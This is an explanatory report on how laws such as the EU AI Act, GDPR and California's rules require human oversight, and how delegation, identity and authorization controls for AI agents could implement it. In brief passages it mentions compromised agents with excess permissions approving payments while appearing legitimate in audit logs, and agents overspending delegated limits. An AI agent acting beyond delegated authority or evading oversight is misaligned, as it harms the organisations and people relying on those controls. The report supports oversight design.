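# Human Oversight Requirements as Delegation and Identity Controls for Automated Systems

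## Oversight, delegated authority and identity: the basic ideas

Human oversight is the ability of people to understand, question, override and stop an automated system while it is in use. Several laws now require it, including the European Union's AI Act. These laws require a person to be in charge, but computers work with accounts, tokens and permissions. A server that receives a request can check which account sent it, whether its credential is valid, and whether the recorded permissions cover the action. None of those checks shows that a person understood the request, wanted it, or could have stopped it.

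That gap has become more serious as people hand whole tasks to agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions through tools such as databases, browsers and payment systems. A language model usually makes the choices. Engineers have responded with controls on who delegates authority to the software, how much they delegate, for how long, and how that authority can be traced back to a known person. Specialists disagree about whether such controls are oversight, part of oversight, or ordinary security under another name.

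### Forms of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor what the system does and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law call for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign and train the overseer (the person who supervises the system), so a user who happens to be watching does not count. The overseer also needs enough understanding to notice trouble and enough control to intervene. The paper warns about arrangements that make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

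The usual labels describe where the person stands relative to a "loop". A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, a human on the loop supervises and can step in, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews results in bulk. These labels don't have fixed meanings, so two people can agree that a system needs a human in the loop and want quite different things. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three separate traditions: aviation, where the human is there to prevent accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorizes consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human supplies feedback that improves the model.

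Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test by asking what happens if the person does nothing. Some systems produce no decision without the person's contribution, while others run by default and let the person divert or halt them. If the person falls asleep, software that needs approval does nothing, but software that only allows a short time to veto carries out all its planned actions. Older scales of automation put these two designs on adjacent levels, as if the second were just slightly more automatic.

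Review after the fact is weaker than live supervision in one respect. Someone who reads last week's logs can change how the system behaves next week, but the decisions in the logs have already taken effect. The distinction depends on whether the reviewer can act before decisions take effect, not on how much time passes. Baum and Laux therefore still count it as live supervision when a system holds its decisions overnight until a reviewer releases them.

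Baum and Laux also describe a form of oversight that the loop labels tend not to cover, in which a person sets limits before the system runs. In their example of emergency braking in an autonomous car, no driver can intervene in the half-second that counts, but somebody can adjust the trigger distance beforehand and revise it with experience. A spending limit on an agent works the same way, so controls on authority most resemble this form of oversight. Baum and Laux consider a limit that nobody can revisit to be just a design choice, and they count the person who sets a limit as an overseer only if that person is also prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system and step in.

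Each form of oversight has drawbacks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval before each action gives the strongest control but is slow, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Live supervision depends on vigilance, which fades. Bulk review scales well but catches harm to an individual late. The same work calls approving every action of a long-running agent impossible by construction. That seems right for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, but too strong for one with only two or three steps that matter, since a person could approve just those. The work itself recommends mixing the forms according to the stakes, with individual approval above a certain value. Supervising an agent live requires some signal that separates a bad action from a merely unusual one, and reviewing it later requires a record of what it did. *What UI Design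 Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that delayed review will become more common because it can keep up with more autonomous systems.

### Lending a calendar

The terms for delegated authority are easiest to learn from an everyday example. Suppose Ana wants a scheduling app to arrange her meetings, and the app needs access to her online calendar.

Ana could give the app her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the technical standard for a better method, lists the problems with this. The app has to store the password. It gets far more access than it needs, and Ana cannot limit that access to part of her data or to a period of time. She cannot cut off one app without changing the password, which cuts off every other app that uses it. Anyone who breaks into one of those apps gets the password and everything it protects.

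OAuth replaces the password with a separate credential. The app sends Ana to a sign-in service that the calendar trusts. She signs in there, so the app never sees her password, and she agrees to what the app has requested. The sign-in service then issues the app an access token, a credential that represents specific permissions for a set period. The app presents the token with each request, and the calendar checks it before answering. Ana can later withdraw the app's access without changing her password. Withdrawing authority before it expires is called revocation.

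That exchange involves both authentication and authorization, which people often confuse. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization decides whether to allow it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a service can verify which agent sent a request without establishing whether anyone allowed that agent to take that specific action for that specific person.

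Authentication also does not establish a person's real identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the federal guidelines on digital identity, and its *Glossary* defines authentication as proving possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a security device, that belongs with an account. A successful sign-in therefore shows only that somebody controls Ana's authenticator. To find out whether the account belongs to a real person named Ana, a service uses identity proofing, which means collecting and checking evidence about who she is. Services often skip this step, and NIST accepts anonymous and pseudonymous accounts where a service has no need to know the real person. Such accounts are enough for a calendar, but a company that wants to know who committed its money probably needs identity proofing.

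"Authorization" can also mislead, because in an office it is something a manager does, while NIST defines it as a decision to grant access, "typically automated". Ana acted once, when she agreed to the app's request. Software makes all the later decisions by comparing each request with what she granted, even while she is asleep or after she has forgotten that the app exists.

The token's scope is the set of actions Ana has allowed the app to take and the resources they apply to. Google offers developers several scopes for its calendar. One covers viewing events on all of a user's calendars, another covers viewing and editing those events, and the broadest allows an app to see, edit, share and permanently delete every calendar the user can access. Google tells developers to request the narrowest scope their app needs. Ana's app probably needs the scope for viewing and editing events, which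 would still let it cancel all her meetings.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a later extension of the standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, draws the last distinction, between impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the receiving service cannot distinguish the app from Ana. Under delegation, the app keeps its own identity, and the service can identify both the app and the person it represents. If a meeting disappears, the log attributes the deletion to Ana under impersonation, but to the scheduling app acting for Ana under delegation, so only in the second case can someone later tell the two actors apart. The distinction does not determine how much power the app has, since an impersonation token can be narrow, brief or limited to a single use, and a delegated token can be far too broad.

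### Buying laptops

The same ideas become more demanding when money is involved. Suppose a company allows a purchasing officer to spend 5,000 euros per order and 20,000 euros a month. The officer asks an agent to buy laptops for at most 4,000 euros in total.

The company set the first two limits and the officer set the third, which applies to the whole task. Suppose the agent places two orders of 3,000 euros each. Each order passes the 5,000-euro check and the total is within the monthly limit, but it exceeds the officer's limit by 2,000 euros. Or suppose the officer has already spent 17,000 euros this month. Only 3,000 euros of authority remain, so the officer cannot delegate 4,000. Under the rule engineers call attenuation, authority may shrink but never grow as one party passes it to another.

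The three parties who have to rely on the purchase need different information.

- The company needs to know which employee started the task and whether that employee still holds the purchasing role. It needs to know which agent is acting, how much the agent has spent against all three limits, and how to stop it halfway through.
- The supplier needs to know that the order binds the company, that the agent's authority covers this order at this price, and that nobody has withdrawn that authority in the meantime. It has no use for the officer's monthly total, which the company may prefer to keep private.
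- An auditor, perhaps a year later, needs to know what the officer asked for, which limits were in force that day, what the agent bought or tried to buy, and whether a person approved any of it. The auditor also needs some reason to believe that nobody has altered the record since.

Industry groups have asked for something close to the auditor's list. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, describes their case for making the link to an identity, the terms of the delegation and the context of the transaction auditable, with a clear line between what the human intended and what the agent did. That line is hard to draw. Guidance from cyber agencies, reported by the trade outlet Enterprise Security Tech, describes compromised agents with excessive permissions approving payments and changing contracts while looking legitimate in the audit logs.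 In such a case, the laptop auditor would learn very little from a log of valid credentials.

Everyone in the laptop case either delegated authority or is dealing with someone who did. When an automated system rejects a loan application, however, the applicant has delegated no authority, holds no token and appears in no record of delegation, yet bears the consequences. Controls that suit the laptop purchase offer much less to an affected person like this applicant.

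### Why agents made the question pressing

Companies have given accounts to software for decades, but Surapani and colleagues say that agents, unlike earlier software, choose their own steps. A conventional automated account runs a stable program against resources that someone specified in advance, whereas an agent turns a goal into actions, chooses among tools as it goes, and adjusts its next steps based on what it reads. The officer who asks an agent for laptops does not specify which shops to visit or how many orders to place. Agents also have a growing number of tools to choose from. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for a single connection standard, the Model Context Protocol.

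In NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo report that people have quickly taken to giving agents their own personal or work credentials, as well as long-lived keys that work for anyone who gets hold of them. An agent that uses the officer's password to buy laptops has the officer's limits of 5,000 and 20,000 euros. The 4,000-euro limit exists only in the instruction, and the supplier sees the officer as the buyer.

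NIST has treated the matter as unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone's behalf, how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, and how to trace an action to human authorization in a way that nobody can later deny. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of the responses and is still taking comments.

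There are four competing views on what to do. Fisher and Galluzzo, in the NIST post, want to build on existing identity standards. They would give each agent its own identifier and credentials, tie those to the user or system that operates it, and use protocols such as OAuth that already handle much of the problem. If they are right, the approach used in the calendar case would solve most of the laptop case, and the trouble is that people in a hurry skip it.

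Surapani and colleagues want to check the agent's authority at every action. A valid token is little evidence that a particular order, at a particular price, belongs to the task the officer set. They would therefore treat the model's choice as a proposal and test each request when the agent makes it.

Others emphasize proving which person approved. In their view, the laptop order should be traceable to an identifiable human who accepted its terms, with evidence strong enough to hold up if that person later denies accepting them.

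The remaining view is that such controls, however good, cannot supply oversight. It draws on Baum and Laux's point that a person who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgment, is not an overseer. The standards, the checks on each action and the proof of approval are compatible, so a company could adopt all three. If the sceptics are right, a company that did so could still have no one overseeing its system.

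## What laws and official guidance ask of the overseer

Whether a company's system has human oversight depends partly on what the law expects an overseer to be able to do. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers this in the most detail, and it places the duties on the organisations around the overseer. The provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, must build it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system, must find those people and equip them. Data protection law focuses on the person affected by a decision and is concerned with whether a human took a real part in making it. Unlike these laws, the guidelines, checklists and frameworks that fill in their details are only advisory, though some of the advice is much more concrete than the law.

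### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The Act's oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two categories of these. The first is AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs an independent check before sale. The second is AI whose intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or screening job applicants. An agent that buys laptops almost certainly fits neither category.

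General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider's manuals and advertising present a system as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples promote them. A company that sets up an ordinary agent to rank job applicants can also become a provider itself, with a provider's duties. These are the Commission's interpretations in a draft, and even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

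Adding a human approver does not take a system out of the high-risk class. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a factor in deciding which systems are high-risk. They also call for agentic systems to be assessed as a whole, so splitting a hiring agent into harmless-looking parts should not keep it out of the class. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that play a minor role, such as performing a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people.

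The European Commission has said little about AI agents specifically. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* explains that agents are not a separate legal category and that the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. It describes the Commission's thinking as "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

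The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the high-risk duties for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Much of the literature still gives August 2026, the date that applied until an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. As of December 2026, nobody yet has to comply with the oversight duties described below. The draft guidelines indicate that, even after the duties begin, a system already on the market generally comes under them only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

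The same amendment weakened a duty that also applies to ordinary agents. The Act originally required every provider and deployer to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among its staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that help staff develop that literacy. The company with the laptop agent must still take such measures, but it no longer has to ensure that its staff reach a given level.

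### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the oversight rule as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires systems to be designed so that natural persons (humans, not companies) can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". That period could mean the moment of each decision or the system's whole working life. If it means the whole working life, someone who reviews last week's decisions might count as overseeing the system.

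Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The paragraph does not list financial loss to the deployer, so an agent that overspends by 2,000 euros on laptops has probably not caused the kind of harm that Article 14 is meant to prevent. Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

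Paragraph 4, the core of the rule, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that gives overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Point (a) is the ability to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. For example, a loan officer would need to know that a scoring model is unreliable for people with short credit histories, and would need a way to notice that refusals in one district had doubled since Monday.

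Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of this tendency, but the point doesn't require proof that they resist it. On a lenient reading, a brief mention in a training course might be enough.

Point (c) is the ability to interpret the output correctly, using the tools available. If the screen shows 62, the officer has to know whether that is a probability of repayment, a rank among applicants, or a number that means little without the bank's threshold.

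Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The loan officer disregards a score by deciding on the file alone, overrides a refusal by approving the loan, and reverses a refusal by withdrawing a letter that has already gone out. With agents, reversal is often the difficult power to exercise, because a sent email can't be recalled and a supplier may not take the laptops back.

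Point (e) covers the ability to intervene or to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A scoring model can halt safely because the remaining files just wait. An agent that halts between placing an order and paying for it may leave the company with a debt that nobody is tracking. Revoking its access token would block the agent's access without settling the order, so revocation meets only part of point (e).

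### Who has to oversee, and whose name goes into the log

Article 14 is addressed to the provider, and the five abilities it lists could belong to anyone using the system. Article 26 covers the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act does not specify how much competence is enough or require deployers to keep a register of overseers, and it leaves them free to organise their own resources.

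Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk. The deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If an Annex III system makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is using the system on them. The loan applicant would therefore learn about the scoring software, but not who was supervising it.

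The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

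According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs of these biometric systems must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. This is the only type of system in Annex III for which the Act requires a log of who confirmed the result. Other high-risk systems must also record events automatically, so that someone can spot risks and monitor operation, but Article 12 does not require their logs to show who oversaw the system.

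Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. An auditor who arrives after a year, as in the laptop example, could find that the deployer had lawfully deleted all the logs.

### The draft standard on human oversight

The law leaves much of the detail of terms such as "effectively" and "necessary" to technical standards. These standards are voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Providers therefore have a strong reason to follow it, and its drafters have considerable influence over what oversight means in practice.

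The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting the standards, and some of the literature has confused their numbering. An older entry in the catalogue of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia describes prEN 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The May 2026 draft of Part 1, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Its clause on recording the people involved in review is in the part on remote biometric identification, as in the Act.

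Human oversight has moved to Part 3, prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it for comment as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The enquiry period ended on 7 October 2026, and DIN still listed it as a draft in November. The contents page divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, which supports the wider reading of "in use" in Article 14(1). It lists clauses on reaction time, overloaded overseers, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as well as separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. The draft also covers testing for automation bias, which Article 14 does not explicitly require.

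The final version could come fairly quickly, because CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed AI standards to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with any comments held over to the next edition. The first standard to get through, EN 18286, covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect on 14 October 2026 with its citation in the Official Journal. Providers who want a presumption that their oversight arrangements comply will have to wait for Part 3.

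### When a human counts under data protection law

The loan applicant has some protection before 2027. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is an online loan refusal with no human intervention. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

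Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". Under guidelines on automated decisions that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the article by having a clerk press "confirm". Human involvement has to be more than a "token gesture", and it has to come from someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. Someone who routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it does not count. The guidelines do not bind courts, but courts have reasoned in similar ways. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers whom its software suspected of fraud.

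The leading judgment is about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the figure to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score and asked it to delete data she believed to be wrong. SCHUFA told her broadly how scoring worked but kept the weighting secret. It argued that it made no decisions itself and that the bank had made this one.

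In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in the case (C-634/21) that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also worried that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's step counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not give one because it did not have the formula. They added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

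SCHUFA matters for any design that relies on a person to make the final decision. Some of the bank's employees presumably had authority to approve loans, but the case depended on how far the outcome followed the score. A permission record can show that a clerk was allowed to depart from the score, but only a record of the clerk's decisions can show whether the clerk ever did.

### Britain and California

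Britain has moved the test from guidance into statute. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations on what qualifies. The act also narrows the test's effect, because solely automated decisions with significant effects are now generally lawful, provided that people can learn about them, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

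California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology are the most explicit of the three. Human involvement requires a decision-maker who does all of the following:

- knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses that output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- has authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

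Suppose a clerk sees only a score and clears eighty loan files an hour. Under the British wording, a court would have to decide whether that review is meaningful, and would probably say no. In California, the clerk fails the second condition because they looked only at the score. The California regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing or jobs, have until January 2027 to comply with this part. They must then give people advance notice and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. One exception covers businesses that offer an appeal to a human reviewer with power to overturn the decision.

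Under the AI Act, a high-risk system stays high-risk however good its overseer is. But under the GDPR, the British act and the California regulations, sufficient human involvement takes a decision out of the rules on automated decisions. The second approach gives companies a reason to describe their clerks as decision-makers, so the quality of the evidence about those clerks is important.

### More detailed advice from the EDPS and Singapore

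In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which describes what such evidence could look like. The checklist is a self-assessment tool, and the EDPS says it is not for formal compliance checks. Much of it turns general legal language into things an auditor could count.

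For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on individuals, such as disciplinary proceedings or a withdrawal of funds, it recommends the four-eyes principle, in which more than one person reviews the case independently. Institutions should record how often reviewers disagree and have a documented way of breaking ties. Operators should have formal authority to "stop the line" by pausing or halting the whole system when they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal. Without that protection, employees may be afraid to use their authority.

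The EDPS is also unusually specific about working conditions, suggesting a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and compulsory breaks after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. Managers should record and analyse every override and audit a sample of the decision logs (10%, for example). They should also insert artificial errors at regular intervals, where this is safe, and measure how accurately and quickly operators respond. Of the measures on the checklist, this one comes closest to testing whether the overseer is paying attention. The EDPS also warns that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a design problem and should not be used until the problem is fixed.

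None of the texts so far was written for a case like the laptop purchase. The closest official guidance is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which appeared in January 2026 and reached version 1.5 in May. The framework is voluntary, and *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the launch notice from the ministry MDDI, describes it as a "living document". One section covers bounding risk in advance through limits and permissions for agents, and another covers making humans meaningfully accountable.

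The law firm CMS reports in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* that the framework recommends tying agents to a human user or department that authorises their actions. It also recommends that organisations divide responsibilities clearly and design agents to seek human approval at certain points. Allowing a department to authorise actions is a weakness, because no one can ask a department what it understood when it approved an order. Under the framework, users should not grant an agent more authority than they hold themselves, which is the attenuation rule at its first step. That rule would still let a purchasing officer with 3,000 euros left this month hand over all of it for a task that needs 500, so the separate advice on limits is also needed.

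The binding rules are therefore strongest for the loan applicant, who delegated nothing. The advice that covers delegation most directly is not legally binding.

### Eight demands

Together, the texts set out eight requirements for an oversight arrangement, though none covers all eight in full. The requirement to give the overseer enough time has the weakest legal basis. A deployer could argue that "necessary support" in Article 26 has nothing to do with workload, and California requires the reviewer to analyse the relevant information, which only implies that the reviewer has time to do it. The AI Act requirements in the table become binding in December 2027 and August 2028.

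| Demand | Where binding law contains it | What advisory texts and drafts add |
|---|---|---|
| A named person | AI Act, Article 26(2): deployers assign natural persons. Article 12(3): logs identify them, for remote biometric identification only | IMDA: a user or department behind each agent |
| Competence | AI Act, Article 26(2); California | EDPS: a list of required skills for each critical role |
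| Authority | AI Act, Article 26(2); California | EDPS: power to override written into the job description |
| Understanding | AI Act, Article 14(4)(a) to (c); California | EDPS: plain-language reasons for each decision |
| Time | Nowhere expressly | EDPS: workload limits. DIN: draft clauses on reaction time and overload |
| Power to override | AI Act, Article 14(4)(d); California | DIN: separate draft clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing |
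| Power to stop | AI Act, Articles 14(4)(e) and 26(5) | EDPS: authority to halt the system without reprisal |
| A record | AI Act, Articles 12 and 26(6) | EDPS: every override logged and analysed |

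## How legal clauses are rewritten as control requirements

An engineer cannot implement a requirement such as "power to stop" until somebody decides who must be able to stop what, and how fast. Harmonised standards should eventually specify these details, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. But the European standard on human oversight is still a draft. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published interim advice in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), and several groups of researchers have produced translations of their own. These differ a good deal, although they all start from the same short article.

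### From a clause to a test

The method has four steps. The stop button in Article 14(4)(e) makes a convenient example.

1. Split the clause into single demands. The overseer must be able to interrupt the system, and the system must then halt in a safe state. A button that freezes an agent halfway through a payment meets only the demand for interruption.
2. Say who must do what to which system. The provider builds the stop function, while the deployer chooses someone to use it and gives that person the authority to do so. "The system" has to include any other agents that the agent has started, or the button will halt only part of the work.
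3. Choose a control for each demand. Here it could be a function that blocks new actions at once and either completes or cancels the one under way.
4. Choose a test that would show the control working. A tester could start a purchase, introduce a fault without warning the overseer, and see whether the overseer halts the agent within sixty seconds and leaves no half-finished order. The sixty seconds are not in the Act, so the organisation has to work out a limit from how quickly harm would follow.

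*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) defines controls as process-based safeguards, such as governance structures and documentation, and testing as empirical evaluation of a system under specified conditions. Under these definitions, having a stop function is a control, and checking whether an overseer can stop the system within sixty seconds is a test. The test's scope also matters, because sending the stop command a thousand times can show that the agent always halts, but not whether anyone on the night shift would notice a reason to send it.

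Some translations concentrate on the early steps. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) breaks Article 14 into numbered questions about hiring software, including who is responsible for oversight, at which stages it takes place, and how much AI literacy the overseers need. These are good questions to put to a supplier, but a company could answer all three in writing before anyone had tried to stop the system.

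*SARC* (2026), a framework for building rules into agents, turns one legal obligation into a software check. For a purchasing agent, it interprets "effective oversight" to mean that any order of 50,000 euros or more waits until a designated person approves, refuses or changes it, and that the software refuses the order if nobody answers within 600 seconds. A computer can check that condition exactly from the tool the agent is calling and the amount. The rule records its legal source, its type, the condition, the point at which the software checks it, and the response.

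Nearly all the legal work went into choosing the thresholds of 50,000 euros and 600 seconds, and the steps after that are mechanical. Neither number comes from the Act, and *SARC* leaves both to the organisation, its lawyers and the managers concerned. *SARC* acknowledges that a system can keep clean records while applying a wrong reading of the law, in which case it is auditable but not compliant. The paper therefore recommends giving every threshold an owner, an approval record and an effective date.

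The example has three weaknesses. An ordinary purchasing agent is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 14 would not apply to it. The condition is applied to each order separately, so two orders of 30,000 euros would pass. Refusing when nobody answers is a safe default for office equipment, but it could do serious harm if the agent were paying someone's disability benefit.

The paper is more useful on the reviewer's time, because it treats requests for approval as a queue. With a single reviewer, its formula for the average wait reduces to

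W = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

where λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour and μ is the number the reviewer can handle per hour. A reviewer who needs five minutes for each order can handle twelve. If six orders arrive per hour, the average wait is five minutes. If ten arrive, it is 25 minutes, far beyond the 600-second limit, so the software would refuse some orders before anyone had looked at them. A company that adds more cases to the approval list "to be safe" can therefore end up with less oversight.

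*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a structured record can serve as evidence of oversight under Article 14, but that it does not fulfill the duty.

### Four translations of Article 14

Buscemi and colleagues, writing for people who assess systems, divide the Act's high-risk duties into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. Seven of these activities cover oversight: manual override, supervisory control, documented governance, informed consent, user preferences, opting in or out, and tamper-evident audit trails. The paper classes all seven as controls rather than tests, whereas its activities for robustness include stress tests and deliberate attacks. An assessor who followed the mapping would try to break the model but only inspect the arrangements for overseeing it. Confirming that an operator can take control "at any time" does sound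 like something an assessor could test, so calling it a control may understate what it involves. But none of the seven activities measures whether an overseer notices a problem and acts in time. The mapping leaves that to the organisation, along with the overseer's training.

The paper applies the mapping to software that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles, developed with the Swedish manufacturer Scania. For manual override, it records that engineers and operators can override and relabel the software's decisions "during development". Article 14 is about the period when a system is in use, so this entry doesn't show that the software meets the requirement.

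*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) translates the law into rules about an agent's whole sequence of actions. Each rule takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed next step and facts shared across the organisation, and returns the probability that the step would break a policy. Article 14 becomes a pause for human approval. In the paper's example, a high-risk agent may not act outside the company unless a human approval appears among its earlier steps. Read literally, that rule would accept an approval given for a different action, so an implementer would have to tie each approval to the action it covers.

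The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing software of this kind. The paper leaves organisations to decide how much risk to tolerate and when a score should trigger a pause. Those decisions need data on real violations, which the authors say is not yet available at the necessary scale.

Surapani and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They start from known security failures, derive seven requirements for agent authorization, and then ask which legal duties these might help with. The requirements are:

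- a verified chain of people and software behind every action;
- explicit delegation;
- authority that only shrinks as it passes down the chain;
- limits on what an agent can accumulate across steps;
- authority that ends with the task;
- an independent component that can refuse each action;
- records that resist tampering.

They connect Article 14 mainly to authority that someone can withdraw during a task and to the component that can refuse an action, neither of which a consent screen at the start provides. They point out that the Act prescribes outcomes but no particular architecture, so no regulation requires their seven items. They specify that an approval request should show details including the operation, its arguments, the sources that influenced it and the scope of the delegated authority. They leave the number of requests to send as an open research question.

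*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) puts most of the overseer's work before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, the person responsible writes an agenda covering the agent's purposes and boundaries, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions for handing control back. Afterwards, that person compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda. In the paper's example, a secretary agent has a sensible reason for declining each meeting, but over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision, a pattern that an overseer approving refusals one at a time would miss.

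Baum and colleagues match three properties of such an arrangement to parts of Article 14(4). The ability to read whole runs against the agenda corresponds to monitoring in point (a). An agenda that states reasons, rather than a flat list of rules, helps with interpretation in point (c). The ability to revise the agenda, combined with tripwires and handovers, supports the powers to override and stop in points (d) and (e). Choosing a competent overseer remains the deployer's job, and Baum and colleagues warn that an overseer without enough time and support will fail even if the design is sound. They conclude that companies should postpone high-risk deployments if current systems lack the three properties, but leave open whether going ahead anyway would breach Article 14.

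None of the four includes a separate control for automation bias, covered in point (b), or translates the two-person rule into a control. The second omission is odd, because the two-person rule is the easiest part of the article to translate.

### The two-person rule

Article 14(5) requires two competent people to have separately verified a biometric match before a deployer acts on it. A designer can turn most of that into a condition for releasing the match:

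- two confirmations of this match exist, from accounts that belong to two different people;
- each person authenticated before confirming;
- each held the role of trained reviewer at that moment, and the log records the role and the identity;
- neither could see the other's answer before giving their own.

To test these requirements, a tester tries to release a match with one confirmation, with two from the same account, with two from different accounts that belong to one person, and with the account of someone whose training has lapsed. Every attempt should fail. The attempt with one person's two accounts is the hardest to block because different logins don't prove that different people are using them, so the employer has to link each account to a known member of staff. The draft European standard seems to be moving toward similar requirements, as the contents page published by DIN lists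 clauses on technically preventing unreviewed identifications and on the independence and competency of reviewers.

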